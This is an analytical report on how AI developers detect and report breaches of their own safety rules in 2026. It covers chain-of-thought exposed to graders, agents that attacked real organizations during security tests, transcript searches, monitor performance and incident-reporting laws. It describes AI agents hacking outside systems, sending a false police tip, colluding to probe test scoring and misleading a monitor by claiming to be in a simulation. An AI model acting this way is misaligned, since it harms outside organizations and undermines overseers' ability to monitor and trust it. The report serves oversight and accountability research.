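In its commentary, Redwood also thanks Anthropic for reporting the errors openly. It notes that Anthropic's case for the model's safety did not rely much on monitoring the model's reasoning, and it does not think the errors are typical of how carefully the company does its safety work. It thinks the main consequence for now is somewhat less trust in the reasoning of models that are not very dangerous.

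Counting three incidents slightly overstates the problem, because the Opus 4 incident involved an unclear policy rather than a failure to follow one. But two accidental violations in the same model are good evidence that Anthropic lacked a reliable check. Anthropic wrote that errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes reflected "a standard of rigor that would be insufficient" for more capable models, although it did not think the errors posed significant safety risks in Mythos Preview.

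The OpenAI case makes it harder to blame one company's carelessness. Redwood Research thinks OpenAI's detector may reliably solve this particular problem, but warns that both companies need ways to prevent similar mistakes before these affect several models in a row.

### Later safeguards and their limits

In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that it was improving its real-time detection of grading that uses the chain of thought, its safeguards against accidents, its stress tests of monitorability, and the internal guidance and checks that help staff catch problems before a release. Real-time detection, like other automated monitoring, will catch only the kinds of exposure it was built to recognize. OpenAI has also promised to publish monitorability results for future advanced reasoning models, and has added such results to its reports on several older models.

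A company could follow the rule perfectly and still lose the ability to monitor its models. In November 2026, Pachocki and colleagues reported OpenAI's research into other causes in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* Better base models (models before reinforcement learning) and some design changes improved models' ability to reason without writing anything down. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase a model's control over what it writes. The researchers expect models to become harder to monitor as they become more intelligent, although they describe their measures as imperfect. Redwood Research had already warned in its review against focusing too much on accidental grading, because other causes could easily have larger effects.

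Some of the damage may be repairable. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra stage of training that rewards a model when its reasoning is informative about its output. Bakker and Anwar tested it on three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor, including one that had learned to evade a monitor, and monitorability improved in all three.

This repair directly trains the chain of thought, so it would break a rule against any optimization pressure on the reasoning. A developer using it would need an exception for rewards that make reasoning more informative. Auditors who found reasoning in a grader's input would then also have to find out what the grader was rewarding before they could call it a violation.

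## Unauthorized actions by AI agents found months later

The training errors at Anthropic and OpenAI stayed inside the companies' own systems. In 2026 both companies also learned that their AI agents, which carry out long tasks by running commands and using websites, had acted without permission on other organizations' computers. Anthropic had transcripts of its agents' reasoning and actions, but nobody read the relevant ones for months.

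Anthropic's four most serious incidents happened in security tests built by an outside company, Irregular. In each test, a Claude model had to break into a practice computer and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The model was told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open, and the model attacked real organizations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed three of the incidents on 30 July. Anthropic added the fourth, which was the earliest, in an assessment published on 9 September.

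### When the agents acted and when anyone knew

The table below also covers cases at OpenAI and Google, and a false tip that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* gives the dates for the tip. The dates for the attack on Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data, come mainly from OpenAI's technical report of August 2026. The last row covers a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) that Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions.

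| Incident | Action | Developer recognizes it | Those affected learn of it | Public learns of it | Who found it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: early version of Claude Opus 4.6 in a security test | January | August | Unknown, but by 9 September | 9 September | Anthropic |
| Anthropic: Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal research model in three security tests | April at the earliest | 24 July | From 27 July | 30 July | Anthropic |
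| Google: one case | May | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown; confirmed in September | Unknown |
| OpenAI: agent on Australia's Medicare portal | 18 June | August | 10 September (the government) | Unknown | Unknown |
| OpenAI: agents' attack on Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | By 16 July | 16 July | Hugging Face |
| Anthropic: Claude Haiku 4.5's false police tip | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October | 9 October | Anthropic |
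| UK AISI: Claude Mythos 5 in a security test | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | 4 August | UK AISI |

These dates give the following delays. Where only the month is known, the range runs from the shortest possible delay to the longest.

| Incident | Action to recognition | Recognition to notice | Recognition to publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6 to 8 months | Unknown | 9 to 39 days |
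| Anthropic's other three security tests | At most 114 days | 3 days | 6 days |
| Medicare portal | 44 to 74 days | 10 to 40 days | Unknown |
| Hugging Face | 7 to 9 days | None needed | Public 4 days before recognition |
| Philadelphia police | 72 days | 9 days | 11 days |

In Google's case, three to five months passed between the action and its confirmation, but the dates don't show how much of that time the action went undetected.

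In the cases Anthropic discovered on its own, most of the delay came before anyone at the company knew about them. The Philadelphia police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable. The delay was 81 days, but Anthropic didn't notice the tip until day 72, so same-day notification would have shortened it by only nine days. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* makes the point that legal reporting duties begin only when a company knows about an incident.

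Anthropic's response showed little sign of the slow escalation that kept Wells Fargo's sales goals in place for so long. The company stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations on 23 July, the day it began looking through the transcripts and a day before it identified the three incidents.

Hugging Face noticed the attack on its systems within days, but the two organizations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not detected anything. Scale may partly explain the difference. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* puts the number of agents in the Hugging Face attack at 700. Each of Anthropic's runs involved only one agent, and a single intruder using a weak password is presumably easier to overlook.

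Outsiders can also stop the harm without knowing who caused it. Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, and PyPI's security systems removed it in less than an hour. The Philadelphia police's website filtered out the false tip as spam. Both defenses worked quickly, but neither led Anthropic to discover what its model had done.

An incident from September 2026 could not have gone unnoticed for six months by October, so the incidents from that year that take longest to discover are still unknown and may never be found. The Next Web also mentions a Meta model that hacked a real company during a safety test, but it doesn't give the dates needed to add the incident to the table.

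### Why nobody had read the transcripts

In all four runs of the Opus 4.7 incident, the model eventually wrote in its reasoning that the system it was attacking was real. In one run, it counted 433 "real app users" in the company's data. Anyone who had read those lines would probably have raised an alarm, but no one read them until July.

By then Anthropic had built monitoring for the agents its own staff used. In August it admitted that it had overlooked evaluations in this work, especially those run by outside partners. It monitored some high-risk evaluations as they ran, but it generally only used software to review a sample of the transcripts afterwards.

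A random sample could easily have missed the incidents. Of the 141,006 runs that Anthropic searched in July, six belonged to the first three incidents. A 1% sample would have had about a 6% chance of including any of the six, and a 10% sample about a 47% chance. The 10% sample would have had only about a 0.3% chance of including a run from all three incidents.

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its own models had broken out of a test and reached Hugging Face. This prompted Anthropic to search everything, and it found the three incidents in a day. How long Anthropic took to detect the violations therefore depended less on how hard they were to find than on when OpenAI had reason to disclose its own incident.

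An earlier check could have found the open connection before any model used it. The January model and the internal research model, which ran in April or later, reached the internet by the same route. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew the connection was open, which Anthropic blames on a misunderstanding between them. Making two organizations responsible for a test doesn't add a second check if each relies on the other's description of it.

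### Three searches of old transcripts

#### July: 141,000 transcripts

The July search covered cybersecurity runs in which Anthropic believed Claude could have reached the internet. The company relied on an AI agent to search the transcripts because there were so many of them and it wanted to disclose quickly.

The search missed a set of transcripts in which the model also had internet access, and closer reading of the 141,006 runs could not have made up for that. The selection of transcripts was also unreliable because it began with a judgment about which tests had internet access. Anthropic's earlier mistake about the same question had caused the incidents.

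#### August: the missing set

Anthropic found the missing transcripts in August, while gathering records to share with METR, the independent evaluator. It scanned them and discovered the January incident. METR had not yet examined anything, but Anthropic had to compile its list of records again to prepare for the outside review, and the new list didn't match the first.

Anthropic's post of 31 August still mentioned only the three incidents from July. The company may not have confirmed the fourth by then, since it says it discovered the transcripts in August but does not say what day it discovered the incident. Or it may have held the news for the longer assessment nine days later.

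#### September: 481 million transcripts

Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts in two stages. These included every transcript from the team that attacks its models to find weaknesses, as well as transcripts from training environments, agents working for other agents, and many evaluations unrelated to cybersecurity.

1. Software looked for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses and web addresses. It flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%.
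2. Claude reviewed the flagged transcripts. It found the four known incidents again and no others that were equally severe or worse.

A filter of this kind is the only practical way to begin. At one minute per transcript, a person working full-time would need about 77 years to read 9.2 million of them. Transcripts like those from the four incidents would probably take longer to judge, since each run lasted between roughly 10 and 34 hours.

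The filter excluded about 472 million transcripts from the second stage. It would miss an agent that damaged a system on the company's own network without leaving a public address in the transcript. It would also miss anything outside the collection, which included "many" of the non-cybersecurity evaluations rather than all. In the second stage, Claude could misread a transcript or judge an incident too minor to report.

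The search found all four known incidents again, which is useful but limited evidence that the method works. A search that catches 80% of such incidents would find all four about 41% of the time, so this one could plausibly miss one incident in five. The test was probably also easier than finding unknown incidents, because the people who designed the search already knew what the four looked like.

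The records may also be false. According to noze, 7% of the transcripts METR examined in its investigation of the Hugging Face attack were spoofed. Searching old transcripts works best when another record, such as a network log the agent can't alter, confirms their contents. Anthropic found no attempt by Claude to conceal its actions in the four incidents, so false records were apparently not the problem there.

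### The cases disclosed in October

The September search found no other incidents as serious as the four. A month later, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described several less serious ones. Models had submitted forms on real websites, run commands on a server through a software flaw, and worked around restrictions on data. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic wrote that the cases had minimal real-world impact and that it had briefed the White House and notified each agency.

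In one of these cases, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to the police. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the model was inventing example tasks and carrying them out on randomly chosen webpages. One page concerned an unsolved murder, and the model filled in the form for tips from the public.

This incident would have been harder to find through a search than the earlier ones. The model was supposed to be on the internet, so web addresses in its transcript would not have been suspicious. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* adds that the model's instructions prohibited steps such as logging in or sharing personal information, but not submitting forms. A reviewer who compared the transcript with the instructions might therefore have found no violation. In another evaluation, the same model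 submitted a form several times despite an instruction to stop before the final step, and the same comparison would have revealed the violation.

Outsiders can calculate the delay for the police tip only because the police published the dates. Anthropic withheld the names of the organizations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. As a result, it gave less detail about each case. This is a reasonable way to protect the organizations, but it also prevents anyone else from checking how long Anthropic took.

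Press reports name some of those involved but give few dates. The Insider's *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве*, citing Bloomberg, reports that Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department. It also says that OpenAI had earlier disclosed unintended activity by its agents on the websites of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau. On 9 October, the US government told AI companies to notify those affected by such incidents.

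The number of known cases will probably grow. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic restricts Claude AI internet access after bypassing safeguards* reports that Anthropic is still reviewing transcripts from web-based evaluations, training and its staff's use of agents, and has promised to publish what it finds.

### Would monitors have caught the incidents?

Anthropic ran several of its monitors on the transcripts of the first three incidents to see whether they would have noticed.

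Anthropic's cybersecurity classifiers, which stop customers from using Claude for hacking, would have blocked all three. But they reacted to the instructions, before the model had done anything, because the test was itself a hacking exercise. A company couldn't use them to monitor such tests because they would block the tests from running.

The other two monitors are more informative. "Auto mode" checks each action before a coding agent carries it out and can refuse it. The offline monitor reads transcripts afterwards, looking mainly for catastrophic sabotage but also for unusually reckless behavior. It uses Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, followed by a second filter.

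| Incident | Actions that auto mode would have blocked | Offline monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 66% | Probably missed it; flagged about 1% of actions |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55% | Caught it; flagged about 50% of actions during the attack |
| Internal research model | 7% | Caught it, probably only because the model wrote that it had caused harm |

The offline monitor missed the incident that worries Anthropic most. Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, which led the monitor to classify the activity as allowed. When Anthropic removed Mythos 5's reasoning from the monitor's input, leaving only the instructions, actions and results, the monitor flagged about 50% of the actions, up from about 1%.

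The incident involving the internal research model shows that seeing a model's reasoning can help a monitor. The monitor caught it because the model's reasoning identified the harm, while the actions and their results raised no alarm. Training with a grader that sees the reasoning could teach a model to leave out such statements. In this small test, running the monitor once with the reasoning and once without it, and investigating if either run raised an alarm, would have caught all three incidents. It would also cost more and produce more false alarms.

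At a 1% rate, the monitor would have flagged roughly 19 of the about 1,880 actions in the Mythos 5 run. Whether 19 flags are enough to start an investigation depends on how many a harmless run of the same length produces.

#### Separating the evidence from the explanation

Another Anthropic experiment suggests why the reasoning was so misleading. Researchers showed the result of each action in the Mythos 5 transcript to a fresh copy of the same model, without the rest of the transcript. The copies classified 79% of the results as probably coming from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly identified such evidence as real in only about 1% of cases.

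The model could therefore interpret the evidence, but did so badly in the middle of its task. For an AI auditor, this means that using a different model may matter less than separating the evidence from the agent's explanation of it. The NSA's inspector general had a separate office but missed the alert list by relying on the operational staff's description. The 79% figure doesn't prove that fresh copies would make good auditors, because they would also have to recognize simulations to avoid raising alarms about every practice exercise.

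The AI reviewer in the September search found the Mythos 5 incident again, so it either was harder to persuade than the offline monitor or had better instructions. Anthropic plans to make the offline monitor more robust and has meanwhile added another monitor with instructions aimed at incidents like these.

Anthropic also reports that its new blocking monitors reliably catch models trying to leave their test environment and can stop the run. The tools it announced in October blocked every case in that month's report. However, Anthropic developed the monitors after it knew about the incidents.

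Anthropic also relied heavily on AI graders to classify what the models wrote, and its researchers could not check every grade by hand. They trust comparisons, such as the rise from 1% to 50%, more than any single rate, because a grader that is too strict or too lenient affects both sides of a comparison.

### METR's investigations

METR has investigated the Hugging Face attack, but its investigation of Anthropic's incidents had apparently produced no published findings by early November 2026.

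METR's staff spent six days at OpenAI, without payment, investigating the Hugging Face attack, and published their report on 26 August. According to noze, they found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages. The agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face to learn how the software that scored their test worked.

Anthropic announced on 9 September that it had signed an agreement with METR about Anthropic's own four incidents. METR can read transcripts from outside the periods in which the incidents happened, so it can look for other incidents as well as check Anthropic's explanation of the known ones. Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with METR. The agreement runs for eight weeks at first and can be extended.

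In the meantime, METR published two other reports on Anthropic that readers could easily mistake for the results of its investigation of the hacking incidents. The first reviewed part of the company's August risk report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) explain in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that they worked only from the internal version and that Anthropic could have vetoed publication. Anthropic removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. The second, published on 5 November, covered how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, it is separate from the hacking investigation.

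Almost all the detailed public information about the four incidents therefore comes from Anthropic. The company has published the Mythos 5 transcript, so outsiders can check its interpretation of the most worrying incident, but they can't check whether its searches found everything.

### Disclosing early and correcting later

Anthropic published its first report six days after it found the incidents. It later wrote that its wish to disclose quickly had limited the search and the analysis. The September assessment changed several parts of the initial account.

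| Subject | Report of 30 July | Assessment of 9 September |
|---|---|---|
| Number of incidents | Three | Four |
| Main cause | Closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' alignment | An operational failure and misaligned behavior by the models |
| Mythos 5's claim to be in a simulation | What the model believed | Biased reasoning, and possibly not entirely genuine |
| Internal research model's decision to stop | Consistent with newer models behaving better | Possibly luck |

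In July Anthropic's staff made much the same mistake as the offline monitor. They read Mythos 5's statement that it thought it was in a simulation and reported this as its belief. In September the company conceded that it should not have made such strong claims based only on what the model said.

The change in the last row matters because the July report had cited the internal research model's decision to stop its attack as a reason for cautious optimism. When researchers later restarted the model many times from that point, it stopped again in only about 5.5% of the reruns.

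There is still a strong case for early disclosure. The affected organizations needed to secure their systems, and at least two of them didn't know that anyone had broken in. News of an incident can also lead other developers to check their own records. If OpenAI had said nothing about Hugging Face until its technical report in late August, Anthropic might have started its search five weeks later than it did.

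Most of the July errors concerned the models' motives, which the victims didn't need to know to change their passwords. Anthropic could have published the dates, the damage and the open connection just as quickly and addressed what Claude believed later. The missing fourth incident was more serious, because readers could assume that a search of 141,006 runs was complete. But waiting to publish would not have helped the organization attacked in January. Anthropic found that incident while preparing for the METR review, which it had mentioned in its July report.

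Taking longer didn't prevent mistakes either. The July report stated that the malicious package was online for roughly one hour. The September assessment changed this to about 90 minutes, and the next day Anthropic corrected that figure to less than an hour.

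## Audit schedules and reporting deadlines for AI developers

AI developers still mostly decide for themselves when to check whether they are following their own safety rules. Anthropic, for example, searched its old transcripts in July 2026 because OpenAI had announced an incident, not because an audit was due. Three US states and the European Union have set deadlines for reporting serious incidents, but only Illinois will require yearly outside audits of compliance, starting in 2028.

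### Who checks at Anthropic

At least twelve AI companies have published a safety framework, a document that describes how the company will assess and limit catastrophic risks from its models. Anthropic's framework, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), has been in effect since 8 July. An employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer carries out the policy, approves decisions about developing and releasing models, interprets unclear wording, and receives reports that the company has broken the policy.

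In the Institute of Internal Auditors' model, this officer is part of management and could not vouch for decisions he or she had approved. The policy partly addresses this problem. Employees can report suspected violations anonymously, and at least one of the executives who receive reports does not answer to the officer. Complaints about the officer can go to a board member.

The board receives an update on these reports every quarter, including unfounded ones. This should be harder to overlook than the scattered references Wells Fargo's directors received, although it covers only what employees have noticed and chosen to report. In February 2026, Anthropic also gave staff a way to ask informally whether something might be a violation (Anthropic, 2026). This could help with well-known practices that nobody has checked against the rules.

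In the policy, Anthropic also promises regular internal reviews, without saying how often, and an outside review about once a year. The outside reviewer checks whether Anthropic followed the policy's main procedures but doesn't assess whether the company's judgments about risk were right.

Anthropic published the results of an early self-review in October 2024, about a year after the first version of the policy. The company had finished its latest evaluations three days after the three-month deadline. Some evaluations didn't use basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities, and those in one area weren't designed to establish the safety margin that the policy mentioned. Anthropic had also replaced some test tasks without updating the policy, although one reading of the policy required an update.

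Anthropic judged that none of this had posed more than minimal risk. It responded to the late evaluations by extending the interval between evaluations to six months so that staff would not have to rush. That may well produce better evaluations, but by the mean-lag formula, a dangerous new ability would go unnoticed for three months on average instead of six weeks, even if the evaluations never missed anything.

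The three-day delay was easy to identify because the policy set a specific time limit. The omission of the techniques was probably more important, since it could have made a model look less capable than it was.

### What other developers publish

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., December 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Seven of the twelve scored 0% on internal audit. The median score for having an executive in charge of risk was also 0%, and only Anthropic, which scored 75%, described such a post in detail. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic.

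These scores are based only on what the companies had published. A company with an excellent audit unit would score zero if its framework didn't mention the unit, and a company that promised one but never staffed it could score well. So the assessment is stronger evidence that few companies publicly commit to internal audit than that few companies do it.

A newer assessment, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), covers nine companies and uses evidence up to 3 June 2026. It has no separate indicator for internal audit, so it can't show whether the figure of seven in twelve has changed. For governance and accountability overall, which includes company structure and the treatment of whistleblowers, its expert panel gave Anthropic a B, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C- and Meta a D+. The other five companies received a D- or an F. The index recommends that Google DeepMind set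 up an independent audit and that Meta set up a way to audit its framework, so the panel apparently found no adequate arrangements at either company.

Outsiders can sometimes find violations by comparing a company's documents with its products. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes several cases followed by the Midas Project, a watchdog group. In one, the developer xAI published a rule in August 2025 against deploying any model that lied more than 50% of the time on a certain honesty test. A week later it released a coding model that had lied 71.9% of the time on that test. xAI said the rule didn't apply to a model designed for coding.

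The xAI case was easy to detect because the company had published both the threshold and the score. Outsiders had no such way to discover that graders at Anthropic and OpenAI could read the models' reasoning.

### What the laws require

The table compares the rules in the three states with the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

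| Rule | Start date | Deadline for reporting an incident | What starts the clock | Outside audit of compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | 15 days | "Discovering" the incident | Not required |
| New York, RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | 72 hours | Presumably learning of the incident | Not required |
| Illinois, SB 315 | 1 January 2027 | 72 hours | Learning facts that support a "reasonable belief" that it happened | Yearly from 2028 |
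| EU Code of Practice | August 2025 | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | In practice, knowing that the model was involved | Not required |

#### California and New York

*Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) gives staff at AI companies a summary of the California and EU rules. California's law applies to developers that have trained a model with at least 10²⁶ computing operations, or have begun to. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework and follow it, or pay up to $1 million per violation.

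The 15-day deadline covers four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- death or injury after a developer loses control of a model
- a catastrophic risk that becomes reality
- death or injury after someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works)
- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls.

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has only 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority.

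Accidentally letting a grader read a model's reasoning doesn't seem to fit any of the four categories, and many of the unauthorized actions by AI agents in 2026 may not either. This deadline wouldn't apply to violations outside those categories, even after the company found them.

New York sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours. Kodama and Chen describe its law as otherwise quite similar to California's, so the 72 hours probably also start when the developer learns of the incident.

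#### Illinois

In Illinois, the 72-hour reporting period starts when a developer learns "facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026). The deadline is 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. As with EPA's prudent-person test, a company may not be able to delay the deadline by claiming that its staff hadn't yet recognized an incident that the facts made obvious.

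Somebody still has to learn the facts, and nobody at Anthropic read the transcripts of its agents' attacks for months. It is harder to say whether a company has learned a fact when its monitoring software has flagged a transcript but nobody has opened the alert. This question will probably matter more as companies leave more of the reading to AI.

The audit requirement begins on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the auditor must examine the company's compliance with the law and its internal controls. Testing the controls could be more useful, because it might reveal why violations go unnoticed.

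Auditors can't have any financial interest in the developer apart from their fee, and the fee can't depend on the result, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*. The law firm Wilson Sonsini says the developer must provide all the material reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it has published.

Illinois also requires an anonymous channel for employee reports. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says employees who use it must receive monthly updates, and officers and directors must receive quarterly summaries. California requires a similar channel with monthly updates, but New York's law has no whistleblower provisions.

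#### The European Union

The EU Code gives companies two days to report serious disruption to critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. The company must then send an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that.

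A company can't meet these deadlines until it knows its model was involved, which may be long after the harm became public. If a power grid fails, for example, people will notice the same evening, but tracing the failure to an AI agent could take months.

The Code's eighth commitment requires companies to make someone responsible for providing assurance that their risk management is adequate, and to report the results to the board or an equivalent body. Gomez and colleagues point out that companies can choose who does this work. An internal audit unit could do it, but the Code doesn't require one. The Code also calls for outside experts to evaluate most new frontier models, but these evaluations test what the model can do, so a company could break many of its own training rules without affecting the results.

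### What a deadline cannot shorten

For a violation that a company must report, the longest lawful delay before the regulator hears of it is:

Longest lawful delay = detection lag + reporting deadline

The law limits only the second term. The table applies the formula to three detection lags, including the 72 days that Anthropic took to notice Claude Haiku 4.5's false tip to the Philadelphia police. (The tip may not count as a critical safety incident, but its dates make a useful example.)

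| Detection lag | Longest lawful delay with a 15-day deadline | Longest lawful delay with a 72-hour deadline |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15 days | 3 days |
| 72 days | 87 days | 75 days |
| 1 year | 380 days | 368 days |

Replacing California's deadline with New York's would cut the maximum delay between an incident and its report by 80% if the company notices the incident immediately, but by only 3% if the company takes a year to find it. The shorter deadline is still worth having because getting a report 12 days sooner could matter a great deal in an emergency.

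A reporting deadline that starts at discovery also gives companies a small reason not to search their transcripts for violations, because each one they find adds a deadline to meet and a violation to explain. Lawmakers can't fix this by starting the deadline when the violation begins, because a company would then often miss it before anyone there knew that something was wrong.

California and Illinois require large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally, usually every three months. The summaries are due whether or not the company has discovered an incident, but they won't include violations that the assessments missed.

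### Yearly audits and a new model every 110 days

According to Gomez and colleagues, major AI models come out about every 110 days, so developers release about three between one yearly audit and the next. Individual companies can be faster. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026 and announced Mythos Preview 61 days later. The same training error had affected both models.

If yearly audits caught every violation, violations would go undetected for six months on average, or between one and two releases. If each audit caught half of them, the average would be 18 months, or about five releases. In Illinois, a violation that begins when the law takes effect in January 2027 could last a year before the first required audit starts.

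A developer's rules can change faster than its models. Anthropic issued version 3.0 of its policy on 24 February 2026 and had revised it four times by 8 July, or about every five weeks. Anyone who audits the company's conduct that year will have to work out which version applied on each day.

Gomez and colleagues compare four audit schedules.

| Schedule | Best suited to | Main costs |
|---|---|---|
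| Yearly | Board oversight and controls that change slowly | Findings may be out of date well before the next audit |
| Half-yearly or quarterly | Tests of models and controls that change quickly, especially after an incident | Each audit can take several weeks and distracts safety staff from other work |
| Ad hoc | New risks that the audit plan did not foresee | Gives only limited assurance and disrupts teams that may already be handling an incident |
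| Continuous | Logs, access controls and monitoring | Expensive software, specialist staff, and more sensitive data to protect |

The recommended schedule combines yearly reviews, more frequent audits for a few fast-moving risks, and continuous checks where software can collect the evidence. This mixture seems sensible because each type of audit has a different weakness. Quarterly audits would detect violations after six weeks on average if they caught every one, but few companies in any industry seem to audit that often. An ad hoc review takes six to eight weeks, so it could finish before the next major release, but it starts only once somebody suspects a problem. Continuous auditing is the fastest option for faults that the software can recognize, but somebody also has to audit the software.

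#### What the auditors can see

An audit of board oversight is cheap because auditors can do most of it with interviews and documents, and its findings stay valid longer. But the documents may not match what happens in practice. Gomez and colleagues give the example of Equifax, a credit bureau that suffered a major data breach in 2017. It had risk registers and incident-handling procedures but had left known security flaws unpatched.

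The training errors at Anthropic and OpenAI would also have been hard to find this way, because the evidence was in the graders' input, which the paper puts in its most sensitive category of information, along with model weights and system logs.

Using only outside auditors would mean sharing sensitive material more widely, while using only employees could make the audit look less independent. Gomez and colleagues think the most flexible arrangement is an internal chief auditor who brings in outside specialists. The company can then restrict the most sensitive material to its own auditors or give outsiders temporary, supervised access. OpenAI did something similar for a safety evaluation when it gave the research organization Apollo Research limited access to the reasoning of two models.

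### Did Anthropic publish its Mythos risk discussion late?

A dispute over Claude Mythos Preview shows that even a deadline stated in days can be hard to apply. Anthropic made an early version of the model available to its staff on 24 February 2026, the same day its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect. The policy required the company to publish a discussion of an internal model's risks "within 30 days of determining" that the model was in scope. A model was in scope if Anthropic determined that it could pose "significant risks above and beyond those posed by our public models". Any model used for large-scale, fully autonomous research was automatically in scope.

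Anthropic published its discussion on 7 April, 42 days after the internal release. If it determined on the day of that release that the model was in scope, the discussion was 12 days late. If it reached that conclusion on 8 March or later, or never reached it, the discussion was on time.

#### The critics' argument

The forum post *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos* makes two complaints, one of which concerns the 30 days. Anthropic had written that the risk from a misaligned model was "very low, but higher than for previous models", and that Mythos Preview could significantly affect its earlier risk assessment. Staff were also using Mythos Preview extensively as an autonomous agent. The post's author asked Claude Opus 4.6, another Anthropic model, for an opinion, and it answered that Mythos Preview should probably have been in scope.

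The author was less sure. A risk can be higher than before without being significantly higher, and extensive use as an agent is not necessarily "fully autonomous research". Anthropic also admitted that it did not know how risky the model was at its first internal release. This makes a later determination more plausible, but it also shows a weakness in the clause, because a company can wait longer to publish if it knows less about its model.

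The other complaint is about outside users. The policy required a discussion whenever Anthropic publicly deployed a model significantly more capable than those in its last risk report, with no 30-day allowance. Several large companies had been using Mythos Preview for weeks before 7 April. Anthropic cited the public-deployment clause when it published the discussion, although the general public still couldn't use the model. It is hard to see why giving selected organizations access in April would count as a public deployment if giving others access in March did not.

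A commenter replied that a public deployment is one that any member of the public can use, and that Anthropic might have copied the passage citing the clause from an older document. Under that definition, Anthropic didn't yet owe a discussion under this clause. The complaint about outside users is still stronger, because it relies on Anthropic's own description of the release. But the evidence isn't conclusive, because the policy didn't define "public deployment".

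The post quotes no reply from Anthropic, and its author had to guess at the company's defense. Anthropic has since reworded the clause. Version 3.4 compares an internal model's risks with those of every model whose risks the company has publicly analyzed. But the 30 days still run from "determining" that the new risks are significantly greater, and there is no deadline for determining this.

#### Who could decide

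Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer interprets the policy. An employee who disagreed with an interpretation could file a report, which the board would hear about in its next quarterly update. The officer and the chief executive must both approve the company's risk reports, so the person who interprets the deadline for those reports is also partly responsible for meeting it.

Commercial pressure can affect such judgments. Gallagher quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, as saying it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Karnofsky doesn't believe this pressure led Anthropic to make unreasonable decisions.

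California's attorney general can seek penalties from a company that breaks its published framework, but probably couldn't enforce the 30-day clause in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. That policy describes itself as voluntary and leaves legal requirements like California's to separate documents. According to Gallagher, Anthropic wrote a much thinner document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to satisfy the California law. An Illinois auditor could face the same limit in 2028. Gallagher expects that an auditor who checked Anthropic against the thinner document would probably find that the company had complied.

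That leaves the outside reviewer whom Anthropic has promised to hire about once a year. The review covers procedure, including missed publication deadlines, so the reviewer could ask when Anthropic determined whether Mythos Preview was in scope. If nobody wrote down the date, the reviewer can't tell whether the company met the 30-day deadline either.

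## What shortens the delay

Anthropic could have settled the dispute over Mythos Preview by recording the date when it decided whether the model was in scope. Most other remedies take more effort, and they shorten different parts of the delay. Paying auditors differently, for example, can lead them to report violations they already see, but it won't help them find violations their test can't detect.

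### Auditors whom the factory doesn't choose

Since 1996, factories with high pollution potential in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each factory hires and pays its own auditor, who visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the wastewater and smoke, and sends the results to the state regulator. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that factories paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for audits that typically cost about 40,000 to do properly, so some auditors presumably skipped measurements.

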